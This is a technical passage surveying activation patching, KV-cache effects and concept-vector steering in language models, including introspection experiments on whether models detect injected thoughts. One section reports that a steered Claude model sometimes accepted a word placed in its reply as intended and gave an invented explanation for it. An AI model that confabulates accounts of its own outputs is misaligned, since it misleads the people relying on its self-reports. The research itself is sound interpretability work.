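| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Moving the later entries made almost no difference, so the large losses came from recomputing them. The models were still using information that later tokens had read before the record was removed. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer still appeared in the visible text. Almost all of the extra loss from deleting the records and recomputing the history occurred in those cases, so the recomputed states seem to lack the link between the question and the answer, such as the fact that Mignola was the creator.

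The same leftover information can also interfere with answering questions about the present. Rebuilding the later states raised accuracy on these questions from 84.2% to 95.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 86.3% to 93.7% for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B improved less, and its gain could be due to chance.

Later tokens don't always copy everything the model might need. In another task, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and an update changed the number to 18 with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When Zhou and colleagues hid the whole old record after prefill, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer such as "18 hours" in 36 of 60 cases. When they deleted the record and recomputed the cache, it gave a complete answer in only 3. Hiding only the old number left all 60 answers complete. Later states preserved the unit in some cases, but in others the model still had to read it from the original record.

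A late mask can therefore greatly understate how much an answer depends on the hidden text. For Qwen3-32B on the questions about earlier records, hiding the old record after prefill suggests that the record contributes about 15 percentage points of accuracy. Rebuilding the later states without the record raises that estimate to 52 points.

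## What a successful patch at the last token shows

After the last layer, the model computes its prediction only from the state at the readout position, which is usually the last token of the prompt. Copying that state from the donor run therefore produces the donor's answer in any causal transformer on any task. This is a success by construction, meaning that any mechanism would have produced the full effect at that position and layer, so the last token is usually the easiest place to get an impressive patching result.

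Patching before the first layer is just as predictable, because it changes nothing if both prompts have the same length and end with the same token. For such prompts, recovery at the last token starts at 0 and ends at 1 whatever the model computes, so the experiment can only show how recovery changes in between.

Suppose the last token of a 30-layer model reads a city from an earlier token twice, in layers 10 and 20. If the city is Oslo, these reads add 2 and 6 to the logit difference (the Oslo logit minus the Lima logit). If it is Lima, they subtract the same amounts. The donor run, with Oslo, ends at +8, and the recipient run, with Lima, ends at −8.

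| Last token patched after | Already read in the donor run | Still to be read in the recipient run | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Layer 15 | +2 | −6 | −4 | 0.25 |
| Layer 25 | +8 | 0 | +8 | 1 |

In a model this simple, recovery equals the share of the information that the last token has collected by that layer. Layers in real models interact, so recovery matches that share only roughly, but it rises with depth for the same reason. After a patch in a lower layer, more layers remain that can copy information from the recipient's tokens to the last token.

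If restoring the last token's original state well below the top layer brings back the original answer, the layers above can't be taking in conflicting information from the other positions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used this test on short family stories. In one of them, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to work out how she is related to Michael. The researchers changed one relationship in the story and then restored single states from the original run. They found that pretrained models generally took in information from other positions over more layers when the chain of relationships was longer.

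### The finished answer or its ingredients

In the three-digit additions that Yan studied in Llama-3-8B, patching the last token always transferred the donor's sum from layer 17 onwards. Success at layer 17 is not guaranteed by construction, because 15 attention layers are still to come. It shows that the last token's state already contains all the information needed for the answer. That information could be the finished sum or the two numbers still to be added, because replacing the whole state would give the donor's sum in either case.

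Yan calls this layer the result-writing boundary and edited single digits of the answer in the layers above it. If the sum is 423, for example, subtracting a direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding one for 5 should make the model answer 453. Directions built from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, but worked much better after a learned rotation. Random rotations didn't help. So the upper layers represent the digits of the sum in an editable form. Because these edits act on the sum after the model has computed it, they can't show where the addition took place.

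Researchers can distinguish computing an answer from receiving one by transferring only one part of the problem and predicting an answer that neither prompt would give. For example, the donor prompt could be "two days after Monday" and the recipient "one day after Thursday".

| What the patch brings in | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | Thursday + 1 | Friday |
| The donor's number of days | Thursday + 2 | Saturday |
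| The donor's starting day | Monday + 1 | Tuesday |
| Both, or the finished answer | Monday + 2 | Wednesday |

A late patch gives Wednesday, which is ambiguous. If patching the last token at some layer gives Saturday instead, the number of days has arrived there without the starting day, and the model must still combine them. If the model had worked out the whole answer at an earlier token and copied it to the last one, the output would change directly from Friday to Wednesday as the patch moved to later layers.

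*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports this test on Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 pairs of weekday questions. When the last token was patched at layer 15, the model answered with the recipient's starting day plus the donor's number of days in 81% of cases. Patching the starting day at its own position stopped working after about layer 17, which suggests that attention copies the day to the last token around there. From about layer 18, patching the last token transferred the donor's answer. The last token thus receives the number of days, then the starting day, and the model computes the result at that position.

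One of their examples is ambiguous. It moves "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", and the predicted answer, Saturday, is both Thursday plus two and Monday plus five. With random pairs, this coincidence happens about one time in seven, too rarely to explain the 81%, but removing such pairs is still sensible.

Patching the whole state at the last token can't isolate the starting day, because the state already contains the number of days when the starting day reaches it. Feucht and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of directions that carries one of these inputs, using up to 8 directions for weekdays and months. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace either input separately with more than 95% success. Just after the MLP, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while success with the directions for the answer reached 100%.

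The search picks directions because they work, so some could succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. But the patch at layer 15, which involved no search, supports the same order of events. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that matter for ordinary addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%.

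The result was less clear for ordinary additions, where replacing just one of the two numbers at this point succeeded only about 60% of the time. The model may have partly combined them by then. But the damage from removing the 28 neurons shows that this MLP does much of the adding. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to the model Yan studied, so Yan's patches at layer 17 may have moved numbers that the model had not yet fully added.

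### Donors that share an answer

"Two days after Monday" and "four days after Saturday" both lead to Wednesday. If a patch inserts the finished answer, these two donors should have the same effect. If it inserts only the number of days, a recipient prompt that starts from Thursday should give Saturday with the first donor and Monday with the second.

Feucht and colleagues compared two tasks in this way. August is the eighth month, so a model can answer "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 to February. They patched the last token's state at layer 18 from such questions into ordinary additions, again replacing only selected directions. The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the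 answer to both is March.

The state at layer 18 therefore contains a number that the model has not yet converted into a month. Patching between two month questions would have hidden this step, because the later layers would have turned the donor's number into the donor's month. The model often got the conversion wrong. When it answered a month question incorrectly, patching the state into an addition still produced the right sum in 63% of cases.

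Another useful control keeps the computation the same and changes the wording or the numbers. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used both kinds of control on single attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing a set of five heads led by this one damaged performance on this task far more than on others, and restoring the head's own activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage it had caused.

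Quirke then moved this head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. In the control, a donor prompt with the same operation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, so the head was probably carrying something general about the donor's prompt. Without that control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

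Such an instruction may still exist despite the failed transfers in this study. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and only on attention heads. As a check, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen's residual stream. Success rose from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method may therefore miss instructions that have to override a prompt.

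### Moving a request without its answer

Variengien and Winsor (2025) had already found, in *Look Before You Leap*, a last-token patch that separates two stages of a task. Each prompt contained a story and a question about it. Suppose the donor prompt asks for the city in its own story, and the recipient prompt asks for the main character's name in a story set in Paris. If the patch moves only the request, the model should answer "Paris", which is not the normal answer to either prompt.

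In Pythia-2.8b, patching the last token at layers before 13 left the answer unchanged. At layers 15 and 16, the model applied the donor's request to the recipient's story, as accurately as it normally answers such questions. After layer 27, it gave the donor's answer. This pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. It also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state seems to represent the question's meaning and not just its wording.

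These patches show that the request reaches the last token before the model retrieves the answer, but not that the model works out the request at that position. The effect jumped from nothing to full strength between layers 14 and 15, and Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model had already worked out much of the request at the question's own tokens.

In the vision-language model that Gandikota and colleagues studied, a similar sweep at the final colon had no effect up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29, it moved the location of the right panel, and from layer 30 it copied the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. The sweep alone couldn't show whether the location was computed at the colon, but their tests of the connections from the shape word, described earlier, showed that the location had reached the colon from that word.

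### The donor's language and the recipient's table

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested a quantity that the prompt never states, the language of a passage. Each prompt has its own table assigning letters to four languages, followed by a passage and the question of which letter matches its language. For example, the recipient's table might assign K to Japanese and V to Swedish. If the recipient's passage is Japanese and the donor's is Swedish, a patch that moves only the language should make the model answer V, even if the donor's table gives Swedish a different letter.

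Mazaheri patched a group of tokens at the end of the question in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, and compared the model's scores for the four letters in the recipient's table. The effect is the rate of the predicted letter minus the average rate of the two other wrong letters:

$$\Delta = P(\text{predicted}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{other}_1)+P(\text{other}_2)\big]$$

If a patch only breaks the computation, so that the model picks among the four letters at random, each letter has a rate of 25% and $\Delta$ is 0. Comparing the predicted letter's rate before and after the patch would instead suggest an effect of about 0.25. This comparison gave Mazaheri six false positives in one run.

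| Layers patched | $\Delta$, range over three sets of donor pairs | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 33 | no detectable effect | 91% to 93% |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 45% |
| 48 to 57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 17% to 21% |

The effect at layers 39 and 42 is good evidence that the patch moved the language and that the model then looked it up in the recipient's table. Mazaheri doesn't interpret the results above layer 42 this way, because the model so rarely kept its original answer. But every successful transfer also replaces the original answer, so how often the model chose the other wrong letters is more informative. At layer 39, the figures imply that each of those letters received only about 3% of the answers. From layer 48, each received about a fifth, so much of the change there was disruption.

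Some of the late effect was also copying of the donor's answer. In 8 of the 60 pairs checked, the predicted letter happened to be the donor's own answer. Excluding these pairs hardly changed the rate of the predicted letter at layer 39 (43.3% to 44.2%) but lowered it at layer 57 (36.7% to 28.8%). This pattern is expected if a late patch inserts a nearly finished answer.

The choice of donor for each recipient also mattered. In a second task, where the model had to track objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 parts of the model with four sets of donor-recipient pairs. Between 15 and 23 parts had a significant effect in each set, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the unstable results came from single attention heads with small effects.

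### When the last-token patch has no effect

A patch at the last token can fail even if the donor's state contains relevant information. In the example with two reads, the patch after layer 15 brings in information about Oslo, but the model then reads "Lima" in layer 20 and still answers "Lima". The patch can't change the states at earlier tokens, because causal attention only lets a token read from itself and the tokens before it. Every higher layer can therefore read the recipient's information from those earlier tokens again and restore the old value. An experimenter who only counted changed answers would record no effect, although recovery is 0.25.

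Mazaheri suspects that this explains why early patches failed in the language task. Mazaheri patched one token and measured how far the donor's language rose in a ranking of vocabulary words read from layers 46 to 51. The rise was 0.005 after a patch at layer 33, which could be chance. It was 0.045 after a patch at layer 36 and between 0.087 and 0.089 after patches at layers 39 to 45. The patches left the recipient's passage in place, so the model could have identified the original language again.

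Mazaheri acknowledges other possible explanations. Later layers could have overwritten or weakened the donor's language without reading the passage again, or the patched state might not have fitted the activations around it. The donor's last token may also not have received the language by layer 33. Measurements only three to five layers above the patch found no transfer from that depth either, which makes me doubt that there was much to rebuild. Layer 36, where about half the effect survived, would be a better place to look.

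To test whether the model rebuilds the old value, researchers could patch the last token and block it from attending to the passage in all higher layers. If the donor's language then survived, rebuilding would be the likely reason it doesn't survive without the block. Mazaheri didn't run this test. Replacing the last 12 tokens of the passage with the donor's didn't increase the patch's effect, but this isn't evidence for or against rebuilding, because the rest of the passage still revealed the original language.

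### Effects spread over several positions

The last token may also hold only part of the information. In the language task, patching the final token alone gave a $\Delta$ of 0.025, which could be chance, while patching 12 tokens gave 0.338. Patching the final token still clearly raised the score of the predicted letter relative to the others, so that token had received some information, but the increase was too small to change the model's choice. Measuring scores as well as choices can therefore reveal effects that don't show up in the choices.

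*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives an example where whole layers seem irrelevant at the last token. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B had to classify a goal as short-term, such as cooking dinner for the family, or long-term, such as becoming a top chef. The study used 160 pairs of 34-token prompts. Patching the residual stream at the last token had no detectable effect in layers 0 to 19. Recovery then rose from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27.

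When the study patched attention outputs one layer at a time at the last token, layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 stood out. Layer 18 was also important when the study patched each layer's attention output at all 34 positions together. Patching MLPs at all positions likewise revealed a group in layers 8 to 11 and in layer 18 that patching at the last token had missed. These layers probably act on the tokens of the goal and the question, and the last token receives the results later.

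Patching every position solves this problem but creates another case where success is guaranteed. If researchers replace the whole residual stream at every position after some layer, the rest of the computation is the donor run, so recovery is 1 at every layer and for every mechanism. Replacing only one layer's attention or MLP outputs usually avoids this guarantee, but barely does at the bottom of the network. In the temporal-preference study, layer 0 had very large effects because replacing its outputs at the words of the goal was almost the same as inserting the donor's words, so the study's conclusions exclude layer 0.

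Success can even be guaranteed when most positions stay unpatched. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for two prompts of equal length that differ only at a set of positions $S$, which doesn't include the readout position. Researchers run the recipient prompt and replace the keys and values at $S$ with the donor's in every layer. The proof shows layer by layer that all positions outside $S$ then have exactly the states they had in the donor run:

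1. Before the first layer, the states outside $S$ are the same in both runs, because the tokens are the same.
2. If they are the same on entry to some layer, their queries, keys and values are the same too. The keys and values at $S$ come from the donor, so the attention outputs outside $S$ match those of the donor run.
3. The MLP processes each position separately, so the states outside $S$ still match when they leave the layer.

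The readout position is outside $S$, so the model has to give the donor's prediction. For example, with the prompts "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna" and "Anna Lima … Ben Rome … Anna", replacing the keys and values at the city in every layer would always produce the donor's prediction, even in an untrained model.

Smaller replacements are more informative because they can still fail. Researchers can replace the keys and values in only some layers, or replace the values and leave the keys alone. They can also gradually increase the number of positions, as Mazaheri did in the language task, where $\Delta$ was 0.125 with four tokens, 0.294 with six and 0.338 with twelve. Replacing six tokens produced most of the gain, so the later readout drew on information spread across several tokens at the end of the question.

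## Intervening while the model generates text

Most of the experiments so far measured a single predicted token. When a model writes a longer answer, each new token adds a position to the sequence, and an intervention can act on the prompt, the new positions or both. The same vector, added at the same layer, can have quite different effects depending on when the researcher stops adding it.

### Three routes to a later word

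If a prompt has six tokens and the answer has three, the model chooses the answer tokens from the states at positions 6, 7 and 8, since each token comes from the state one position earlier. A change to the residual stream can affect an answer token by altering the state the model chooses it from, or by altering the keys and values at earlier positions that feed into that state. It can also change an earlier answer token, which the model then reads like any other text.

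| Position changed | Route to the first answer token | Route to the third answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | keys and values | keys and values, first two words |
| 6 | the state that picks it | keys and values, first two words |
| 7 | none | keys and values, second word |
| 8 | none | the state that picks it |

A prompt-only intervention covers positions 1 to 6. It directly affects the choice of the first answer token, but it affects later tokens only through the cache or the words the model has already written. A continuing intervention also covers positions 7 and 8, so it directly affects the choice of every answer token. If a steering vector for "bread" stays on, the model may write "bread" regardless of what it has retained from the prompt.

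Researchers can rule out effects that pass through the written words by giving both runs the same words, or by looking only at the first word where the runs differ. The text before that word is identical in both runs, so it can't have caused the difference.

A prompt-only patch also can't supply anything that the model normally works out in the text it writes. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, used this limit to study Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before answering or skip it. When a model followed a checkable instruction in only one of the two modes, Senthil Kumar copied one layer's attention or MLP outputs at the prompt tokens from the successful run into the failing one. The model then wrote a new response.

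With reasoning on, the models tended to break exact local rules such as "no commas", and 52% of these 156 failures could be repaired by at least one patch. With reasoning off, they tended to fail at things like word counts, and patches repaired only 31% of those 59 failures. Senthil Kumar suggests that some of the help reasoning gives with word counts comes from the reasoning text, which the patched run doesn't write.

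These figures warrant caution. Among the failures that at least one patch repaired, about 77% of all patches worked, and it made little difference whether they replaced attention or MLP outputs. Patches that transfer specific information would normally work in some layers and fail in others. Some of the answers may have been so close to passing that any disturbance was enough to make them pass. Also, if the signal that switches reasoning off comes only at the end of the prompt, copying the states before it has no effect.

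### An edit that outlasts its hook

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, isolated the effect that an edit has through the cache. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it normally answered 17. They then raised the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 at the last position before the number, and removed the edit before the model processed the next token. The answer became 15. Both runs wrote "1" first, and the edit was no longer active when the model chose the second digit, so it could only have changed that digit through the cache.

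The neuron acts after its layer's attention block, so the edit could change keys and values only at that one position in layers 30 to 35 (counted from 0). After "1", the log-odds of 7 over 5 fell from 0.390 in the normal run to −0.030 in the edited run, a change of about 0.42. Copying all the affected keys and values between the runs necessarily reproduced the whole change. Copying those in layers 32 and 33 reproduced about 68% of it.

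In these two layers, the values alone produced about 54% of the full change and the keys about 14%. So the edit worked mainly by changing the information that later tokens received when they attended to the position. These figures don't fully separate content from routing, though, because a changed value in layer 32 can alter a query in layer 33.

Putting the normal entries for layers 32 and 33 into the edited run restored the answer 17, while putting the edited entries into the normal run left the answer at 17. Both swaps shifted the log-odds by almost the same amount, 0.287 and 0.285, but the edited run was only 0.03 from the point where the answer changes, and the normal run was 0.39 away. Counting answers alone would therefore have missed the effect of the second swap.

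Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which an edit had changed the preferred number. On a new prompt, where 17 had a much larger lead, a slightly stronger edit lowered the log-odds from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. The effect through the cache persisted there too, but it was far too small to change the answer.

Some researchers use this persistence deliberately, in a method called cache steering. They change stored keys or values once, after prefill, and every later token attends to the changed entries. Huang and Liu cite work by Belitsky and colleagues in which one such change influenced the text that followed. Pustovit also tried cache steering, by adding differences between caches, and it worked far better on values than on keys. Cache steering is not equivalent to steering the prompt during prefill, because the model has already processed the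 later prompt tokens using the original keys and values.

### A hook that runs at every step

Researchers usually intervene by attaching a hook, a function that the software calls each time a chosen layer runs. With a KV cache, the layer runs once on the whole prompt and then once for each new token, receiving only that token's state.

A hook that adds a vector to every state it receives will steer the answer as well as the prompt, and so will one that changes only the last state it receives. For a 20-token answer, the layer runs once on the prompt, which gives the first token, and 19 more times for the rest, so a hook meant to fire once fires 20 times. If the model then talks about the concept, the intervention on the prompt can seem to have worked, even though steering the new tokens may account for the whole effect. Fixed indices can also cause errors, because index 0 in a decoding step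 is the newest token rather than the first token of the prompt.

The code in vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post about whether models can detect changes to their activations, avoids this mistake. It processes a conversation one turn at a time, adds the vector for the turns it should affect, and removes it before the next turn. It also keeps separate caches for the steered run and the control, because processing a turn extends the cache in place. If the control continued from the steered run's cache, the injected vector would affect the control too.

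With caching switched off, the model recomputes the whole sequence for every new token, so the hook has to fire at every step, but only on the prompt's positions. A researcher can then make the opposite mistake and remove the hook after the first pass, in which case the model generates the second and later answer tokens from the prompt's unedited states. Logging the absolute position of every state the hook changes would catch both mistakes.

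### A cache from before the edit

The other common error is to reuse a cache that the model filled before the edit. If a researcher changes the state at position 3 and then continues from that cache, the edit has no effect. Recomputing only position 3 leaves the cache entries for later positions out of date, as in Li's experiment with a single changed field, so the researcher may mistake a direct effect for the total effect.

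In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) fed the states from one model's lower layers into the upper layers of a related model to find out whether changes learned in later training depend on what the lower layers had learned alongside them. Zhou used a cache only to find the first token on which the two models disagree, then discarded it and recomputed the full sequence with caching off, so that the upper layers computed their own keys and values from the states they received. With the old cache, the upper layers would have used keys and values from a different model.

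Zhou also put a model's own states back into it and confirmed that the logits came out exactly the same. This is a good test of the patching code, but it can't detect outdated cache entries, because the old and new entries are identical. To check the cache, a researcher needs to make an edit that changes the states, then generate a few tokens once with the cache and once with full recomputation. The two runs should give the same logits up to rounding.

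### Steering through the whole answer

These choices matter a lot in introspection experiments, where researchers ask a model about its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models notice a concept that a researcher has added to their activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average of the activations for other words. Lindsey injected the vector from the line break before the question through the end of the answer.

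At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials. Lindsey counted only answers in which the model reported the thought before naming it, so the model couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words.

This rule prevents the model from detecting the injection by reading its own written words, but the vector still acts on every state used to predict a token. That weakens the evidence from naming in particular, because once the model has written that it detects something, an active vector for "bread" makes "bread" a likely next word anyway. Lindsey agrees that naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. To check whether the vectors simply make "yes" more likely, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions that the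 model normally answers with "no", and the share of "yes" answers didn't rise.

### A word placed in the model's mouth

Lindsey's prefill experiment makes better use of position by comparing injections at two points in the conversation. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted it as intended, sometimes with an invented explanation. Injecting the vector in the next turn, on the question about intent, had no similar effect.

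Both injections come before the model's answer, so either could influence it. If having "bread" somewhere in its activations were enough to make the model agree, the later injection should also have worked. Its failure is good evidence that the model's answer depends on states from before the word. The effect also depended on the layer, and was strongest slightly over halfway through the model. The layer that had worked best in the first experiment, about two thirds of the way through, was ineffective here.

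The control doesn't show when the model makes the comparison. The model may attend to the earlier states when it processes the question, or the state at "bread" may already record that the word was expected, and the model may use that record when it processes the question. The causal mask prevents the later injection from changing the state at "bread", so its failure is compatible with both explanations. A researcher could separate them by injecting the vector before the word and restoring the original keys and values at the word itself. If the model still accepted the word, it would have to be using the earlier states through something other than the keys and values at that word.

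### Removing the vector before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a vector to steer layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first user message and a preset reply that contained only a pair of braces. They then removed the vector, added the question about an injected thought and supplied the opening words "The answer is". Any difference between the answers with and without an injection has to come from the cache, because the text is the same in both cases and no vector acts on the state from which the model predicts "yes" or "no".

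When the first message included an explanation of how a model might read its own earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the explanation, it went from 0.2% to 0.3%. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 0.3% to 39.9%, which compares injections under the two prompts.)

Answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that altering the cache shifts any answer the model is unsure of. The explanation also doesn't help every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

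Asking the model which concept was injected gives better evidence. It had to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts, which the researchers reshuffled between trials, so a general push towards "yes" would not help it pick the right number. They measured how much information its choice gave about the injected concept, in bits, where a perfect score would be $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, in predictions read from layer 62. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

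This does not show that the model recognises the concept as injected. The yes-or-no answers were at chance with the prompts that best revealed the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence suggests the model's reports depend on the particular concept, but doesn't establish that the model monitors its own states.

### Stopping at the end of the prompt

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, directly compared prompt-only and continuing steering. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With steering applied throughout, up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers reported an injection (at layer 30), and up to 13.9% named the right concept (at layer 70). They then reran Qwen but stopped steering at the last token of the user's message.

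Detection hardly changed. Compared with continued steering, it was slightly lower at some layers, not significantly different at others, and slightly higher at layer 80 (3.6% against 2.4%). Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, where every difference was significant at p < 0.001, but did not drop significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40.

The difference between layers makes sense given the routes. After an injection in a low layer, the answer's tokens can attend to the altered keys and values in many later layers. After an injection near the top, few such layers remain, so the vector probably produces the name mainly by changing the states used to choose the words. Lederman and Mahowald also found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35. They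 suggest that continued steering needs time to pull the model away from its default guess, which was usually "apple". That word made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers.

They conclude that the model can detect an injection without identifying its content, and that it names the concept by other means. One of their own controls weakens the stopping experiment's support for this. While steering Qwen, they showed it a transcript and asked whether a different model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about that, yet at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself. Its reports about itself stood out mainly at layers 20 to 35, at the higher strengths, and naming didn't fall significantly there. Naming fell sharply in layers where a bias towards "yes" could explain much of the apparent detection.

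Their priming experiment separates the two more reliably, and it uses the route through written words. They replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the name of the injected concept, so the word was already in the text. For injections at layer 35, this raised correct naming in Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. Without an injection, the model still never reported one, so the odd reply alone didn't make it say "yes".

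### Fourteen open models

A replication on 14 open models from five families reached a more sceptical conclusion. It measured how much an injection shifted the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", both on the detection question and on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Averaged over the models, the shift was 0.013 logits larger on the detection question, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163. This difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

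In a second test, the question named a concept. Injecting that concept shifted answers towards "yes" about as much as injecting a different one, and the difference was not significant for any model. Injections also tended to push confident "yes" answers towards "no", which suggests that they make the model less certain of whatever it would have answered.

One of the cache experiment's researchers fairly objected that the replication left the vector on at every position after the injection point, including where the model chooses its answer. The vector disturbs that choice directly, which could easily hide a weaker signal from the cache. So an average of zero under continuous steering doesn't show whether a model can detect an earlier injection once the vector is gone. The objection applies equally to Lindsey's first experiment, which also steered through the answer. Factual controls are still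 necessary after the vector is removed, because the model still reads the altered cache when answering every later question.

According to the replication, probabilities are also the wrong scale for these comparisons, because how much a given shift in logits changes a probability depends on its starting value. To check how much this matters, the last column converts the figures vgel reports for the "cat" vector in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to log-odds.

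| Text added to the steered message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Explanation of introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same explanation, wrong place given for the injection | 3.296% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

Measured in probabilities, the explanation seems to help far more than filler does. Measured in log-odds, the filler moves the answer at least as far, and the explanation mainly makes "yes" more likely before steering. The two texts are similar in length, and both give the vector many more positions to act on. The number of steered positions may therefore matter more here than the text's content, although this result comes from only one vector.

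Telling the model the wrong location for the injection more than halves the effect on both scales. It also raises the rate of false reports, which is harder to explain if this text only makes the prompt longer.

On obvious factual questions after the same explanation, the "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.001% to 0.005%. This is an increase of about 1.6 in log-odds, although rounding makes the figure imprecise. The detection question still shows a larger increase in log-odds, but the difference is much smaller than it is in probability.

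The replication leaves little reason to treat a "yes" given while steering continues as evidence of introspection in these open models. It doesn't undermine the finding that information about a particular concept remains in the cache and can guide a later choice, because that experiment added no vector at the answer position and didn't rely on "yes" answers.

### How later heads read an injected position

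In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined which heads detect such a change. They added a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the changed token or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, before the model had written anything, and did not add the vector at that position.

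Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 66% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The researchers had kept only the concepts that did best in an earlier round, so the rates for arbitrary concepts are probably lower. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance. A bias towards reporting an injection can't explain these results, because it wouldn't help the model pick the right position.

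One or two heads in a later layer, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, help select the position. At the end of the prompt, they attend more to the token just after the injected one. As with "Anna" and "Oslo" in the induction circuit, the useful information is one token to the right. A researcher who blocked attention only to the injected token might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't read the injection. When Zou and colleagues redirected the router heads to the token after a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though less reliably in Gemma.

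Another 32 heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, affect whether the model reports any position at all. To separate the two roles, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. Qwen named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%.

They also tested whether the gate heads respond because the injected run has different keys or a different query. They split the change in each attention score into a part from new keys and a part from the new query, and the change in each head's output into a part from new values and a part from new attention weights. In all three models, removing the parts from new keys and new values lowered accuracy more than removing the others.

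A prompt-only injection should produce this result. It changes keys and values directly at the injected position and, through attention, at later tokens. The query at the end of the prompt can change only after lower layers have attended to these positions. However, the comparison somewhat favours the keys, because Zou and colleagues attributed the interaction between the two changes to the keys.
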